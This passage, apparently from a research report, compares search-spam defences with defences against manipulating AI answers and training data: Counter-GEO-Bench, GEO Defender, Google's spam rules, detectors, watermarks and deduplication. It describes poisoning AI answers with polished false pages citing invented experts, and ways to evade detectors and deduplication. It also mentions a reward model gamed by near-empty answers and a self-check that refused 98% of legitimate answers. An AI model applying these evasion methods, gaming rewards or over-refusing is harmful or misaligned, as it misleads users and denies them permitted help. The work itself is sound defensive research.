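*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026), which cites this result, is a benchmark for defences against false but well-written pages. It started with questions from the 2023 experiment on generative engine optimization (GEO), each with five web pages. For each question, a language model rewrote one page in two ways. The honest version kept the facts but had a clearer structure and a more authoritative tone. The dishonest version had the same kind of polish but added a false claim, backed by invented experts or studies.

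After quality checks, 247 questions remained. Three open models answered each question using the five pages. An answer scored 1 if it asserted the false claim, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. The table shows the average score as a percentage and the share of retrieved passages that each filter removed.

| Filter | Attack score | Removed, original page | Removed, honest rewrite | Removed, false rewrite |
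|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | – | – | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 10.3% |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard are general safety filters that look for harmful content, so they have little to detect in a fluent article with one wrong fact. Another ready-made defence has the model check its own answer against its sources. This check made little difference with two of the models, and with the third it refused 98% of answers even when nobody had tampered with the pages.

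Small differences in the table probably don't mean much. With one model, the scores of 131 answers changed when the Granite Guardian filter was on, 74 of them for the worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim. But it removed only about 17 of the 2,780 passages, so most of the changes must have had another cause, such as variation between runs.

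C-GEO Guard, which the researchers trained to tell false rewrites from honest ones, nearly halved the attack score. It also seems fair to honest authors, because the honest rewrite didn't raise the share of passages that the filter removed. That share includes passages from the four unedited pages, but those pages were the same in every version. The accuracy of answers based on the original or honest pages barely changed.

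The detector worked less well on text that differed more from its training examples, which came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. When GPT-5.5 wrote the false pages from the same instructions, the detector still cut the attack score from 55.7% to 22.1%, though answers based on honest rewrites became about four points less accurate. When GPT-5.5 followed newly written instructions, the detector cut the score only from 50.6% to 34.4%.

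That suggests the detector may work poorly against authors who adapt to it. Zheng and colleagues didn't test authors who know about the detector, but anyone who agrees to use it for defensive research can download it, including a marketer who lies about their purpose.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, built GEO Defender, a defence against optimized pages, including those that contain no false claims. It adjusts a ranker to place a rewritten page below both the original version and another relevant page. It also gives the answering model written advice on which sources to rely on. The researchers tested it on pages rewritten by seven GEO methods, with five answering models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

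Without a defence, 50.3% of answers used the rewritten page as a source. GEO Defender cut this to 6.2%, while the models used slightly more of the other pages and answer quality hardly changed. It also worked on four rewriting methods it had not been trained on. A filter for unusual wording only cut the figure to 50.0%.

This is the largest reduction in any of these tests, but the defence could badly hurt honest authors. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, so a tent reviewer who followed common GEO advice could almost disappear from the answers. Li and colleagues define an attack by the author's intent, which the ranker cannot measure. Their main results also omit how often the answers used the same pages before rewriting, so it is unclear how far below its original position a page falls.

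If search companies adopted such a ranker, many authors would have a reason to stop optimizing, which might be good. Others would look for edits that the ranker doesn't recognise. They could practise against the defence because its code is public, but the main experiments tested only unfamiliar rewriting methods and didn't include authors who practise this way.

There may be no clear line between optimization and manipulation. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a shop that expects people to search for "the best and cheapest smartphone" and claims to sell exactly that. Matching the customer's question is standard search engine optimization (SEO) advice. To decide whether the page is manipulative, someone may have to check whether the claim is true.

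### Google's rules for AI answers

Google now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. An older version of the policy covered only content designed to deceive users or manipulate search systems to rank highly. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, the change came on 15 May 2026, the day it published its guide to AI search. Google called the change a clarification that its spam rules already applied to AI answers.

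Google enforces its policy with automated systems and, where it considers this necessary, human reviewers. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the search results. The policy gives many examples of violations, such as hidden text and large numbers of unoriginal pages, but doesn't define how much ordinary optimization for AI answers is acceptable.

Enforcement also varies by region. In August, Google changed how its rule against renting out a site's reputation applies in the European Economic Area. For users there, it may rank the rented pages separately from the rest of the site instead of penalising them, though it may still penalise them in results elsewhere.

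Google's spam updates can remove a page from AI answers by removing it from ordinary search. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, mentions four spam updates in 2026, though the number of updates does not show how well they work. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, describes reports that a summer update targeted mass-produced AI pages. Schwartz (2026), in *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*, notes that another update finished in October.

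More direct evidence comes from "best of" lists in which a company ranks its own product first. The search consultant Lily Ray studied Google's AI answers to 100 business-software queries. Rijo reports that when an answer cited one of these lists, it omitted the company that wrote the list from its recommendations 83% of the time. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray compared answers from three dates between April and June 2026 and concluded that Google had changed how it treats these pages. A list could help its author's competitors, because an answer can cite the page and recommend the other products on it.

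If Ray is right, this is a promising defence, because a company gains little from a citation that leads customers to a rival. But an AI answer can name only a few brands, and the 83% figure would be more informative if compared with the figure for similar companies that had not published such lists. Rijo also notes that Ray has a commercial interest, having worked with many sites that Google has penalised.

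By contrast, PPC Land reports an analysis by Kevin Indig in which software companies' self-promoting lists gained traffic after an unannounced Google change in January. Indig's newsletter, Growth Memo, cites findings from the analytics company Peec that AI search tools, including Google's, had not demoted such lists in their citations. Traffic, citations and recommendations are different outcomes, so all of these findings could be correct, but they don't establish that the May rule change reduced manipulation.

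### Detecting machine-written training text

A developer can still keep a page out of the training data after a search engine has let it through, for example by running a detector over the crawl and dropping every page it flags as machine-written.

On English text, Open Pangram catches 72.5% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages. At those rates, if 33 of every 100 pages are machine-written, the filter would remove roughly 24 of them, along with about 3 human-written pages. About 9 of the 73 remaining pages, or 12%, would still be machine-written.

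That is a useful reduction, but a developer who used the same detector on bilingual pages would lose more than a quarter of the human-written ones. At the price He and Govindan reported for a better commercial detector, checking every host in Common Crawl's August crawl would cost over $40 million, though a large customer would presumably pay less.

The main objection to filtering with a detector of machine-written text is that it doesn't test for adaptation to graders. It would miss pages adapted by hand and might remove an honest review that a chatbot had tidied up. It would also discard machine-written text that could improve a model, as selected rewrites did in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. Authors can evade the filter by running their drafts through a detector and changing whatever it flags.

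### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model adds to its text as it writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one of them. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured group.

In a 200-token review without a watermark, about 100 tokens should come from the group that the watermark favours. An unmarked review would reach 140 by chance less than once in 100 million times. If the author rewrites half of a watermarked review, the count might fall from 140 to 120, which an unmarked review would reach about once in 350 times. A developer who used 120 as the cut-off on a crawl of 2.2 billion unmarked pages would wrongly flag about 6 million of them.

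None of the studies described here tested watermarks as a filter for training data. The main objection to watermarks is that they depend on cooperation. A spammer can use a model that doesn't add a watermark, and a developer needs the right key or detector for each model that does. Honest people who use a chatbot to correct their grammar might also have more of their pages filtered out than spammers who avoid the watermark.

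A provenance record is a signed statement of who made a file and what they did to it. The signature covers a digital fingerprint of the file, so if the file is changed later, it no longer matches the record. Provenance records could help a developer confirm that a review came from a particular camping magazine, or find the version from before an AI edit.

A provenance record with a valid signature doesn't make a review accurate, and spammers can sign their reviews too. Most existing pages have no provenance record, so a developer who required one would exclude nearly all honest authors along with the spammers. These records are untested as a way to keep adapted text out of training data.

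### Old archives and trusted sites

A developer could avoid most machine-written text by using crawls from before 2022. Authors can't adapt to this defence, because nobody can change what a crawler copied in 2021. The developer has to rely on the date of the crawl rather than the date shown on the page, which a spammer can fake.

The best evidence comes from retraining experiments by Shumailov and colleagues and by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Language models in these experiments got only slightly worse, or no worse, if some or all of the original text stayed in the training data. Neither study tested pages written for AI graders, but both support keeping the original text alongside the new.

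A model trained only on old text would learn nothing about tents released after the cut-off, and people who started writing later would have no influence on it. Old crawls also contain a lot of spam written for earlier search engines.

Another option is to weight training pages by source, favouring those that hand-picked sites link to, as TrustRank did for search. Machine-written text is less common on the most linked-to sites, but none of the studies described here tested whether training on trusted sites produces a better model.

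Spammers would also have more reason to publish on trusted sites. Chen and colleagues found that most of the AI search tools they studied favoured highly ranked domains, and warned that spammers could exploit this through redirects or comments on those sites. Most of the user-written pages in the Cornell Tech experiments were on Reddit, one of the best-known sites on the web. Trusting individual authors might work better than trusting whole sites, but either approach puts an unknown tent reviewer at a disadvantage.

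### Deduplication and secret filters

Deduplication removes repeated text, so a spammer can't gain much by publishing the same article on 1,000 sites. To find near-copies, software can turn each page's short sequences of words into 112 numerical fingerprints and arrange them in 14 groups of 8. It treats two pages as near-copies if all eight fingerprints match in any group. If *s* is the share of word sequences that the pages have in common, the chance of catching the pair is:

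chance = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that deduplication flags two pages as near-duplicates is about 92% if they share four fifths of their word sequences, but only 5% if they share half. A language model can easily produce 1,000 versions of an article with little wording in common.

Deduplication clearly removes a lot of text, and Reflection AI used it to cut its general English data by more than half. There is less evidence that it removes repeated ideas. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the standard methods for removing test questions miss nearly all items that match only in substance. Those methods have a different purpose, but paraphrasing causes the same problem for deduplication. Deduplication can also keep a spammer's copy of the tent review and discard the original.

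Developers can also keep their quality classifier secret or change it from one model to the next. Secrecy may protect a training filter better than it protects a search ranking, which anyone can observe, because authors don't find out whether their pages passed the filter.

Switching to another classifier won't help if it has the same weakness, as the three public classifiers did for Wikipedia-style rewriting. A developer could train the classifier on such rewrites, giving each one the same score as the original page. Researchers repaired a reward model in a similar way, by training it on near-empty answers marked as wrong. None of the studies described here tested a hidden or changing filter against authors who try to get past it.

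### Search defences and their AI counterparts

The matches in the table are approximate, and "untested" means that none of the studies described here tested the defence for the purpose given.

| Search defence | AI counterpart | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring signals that are easy to fake | Blocking user-written sites | One agent; quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 | Works for the blocked sites, but loses first-hand advice |
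| Filters for gibberish and crude spam | Fluency filters and general safety filters | Little or no reduction in attacks | Ineffective against fluent text |
| Panda's demotion of low-quality pages | C-GEO Guard | Attack score fell from 55.7% to 29.2% | Promising; untested against authors who adapt to it |
| Penguin's demotion of manipulative sites | GEO Defender | Use of optimized pages fell from 50.3% to 6.2% | Strong effect, but penalises honest optimizers; untested against authors who practise on it |
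| Spam policies and manual penalties | Google's rule on AI answers | Conflicting industry data on self-promoting lists | Unclear |
| Software that recognises spam pages | AI-text detectors for training data | Known error rates on old pages and test texts | Partial; misses hand-edited text |
| Labels such as nofollow | Watermarks and provenance records | Mechanism only | Untested as a training-data filter |
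| No close equivalent, since search needs new pages | Archives from before 2022 | Small retraining experiments | Useful alongside new text; authors can't adapt to it |
| TrustRank | Choosing training data by trusted source | Less machine-written text on well-linked sites | Untested |
| Removing duplicate results | Deduplicating training data | Removes much repeated text | Works on copies; untested against mass paraphrasing |
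| Secret ranking formulas | Hidden or changing quality classifiers | Three public classifiers shared a weakness | Untested |
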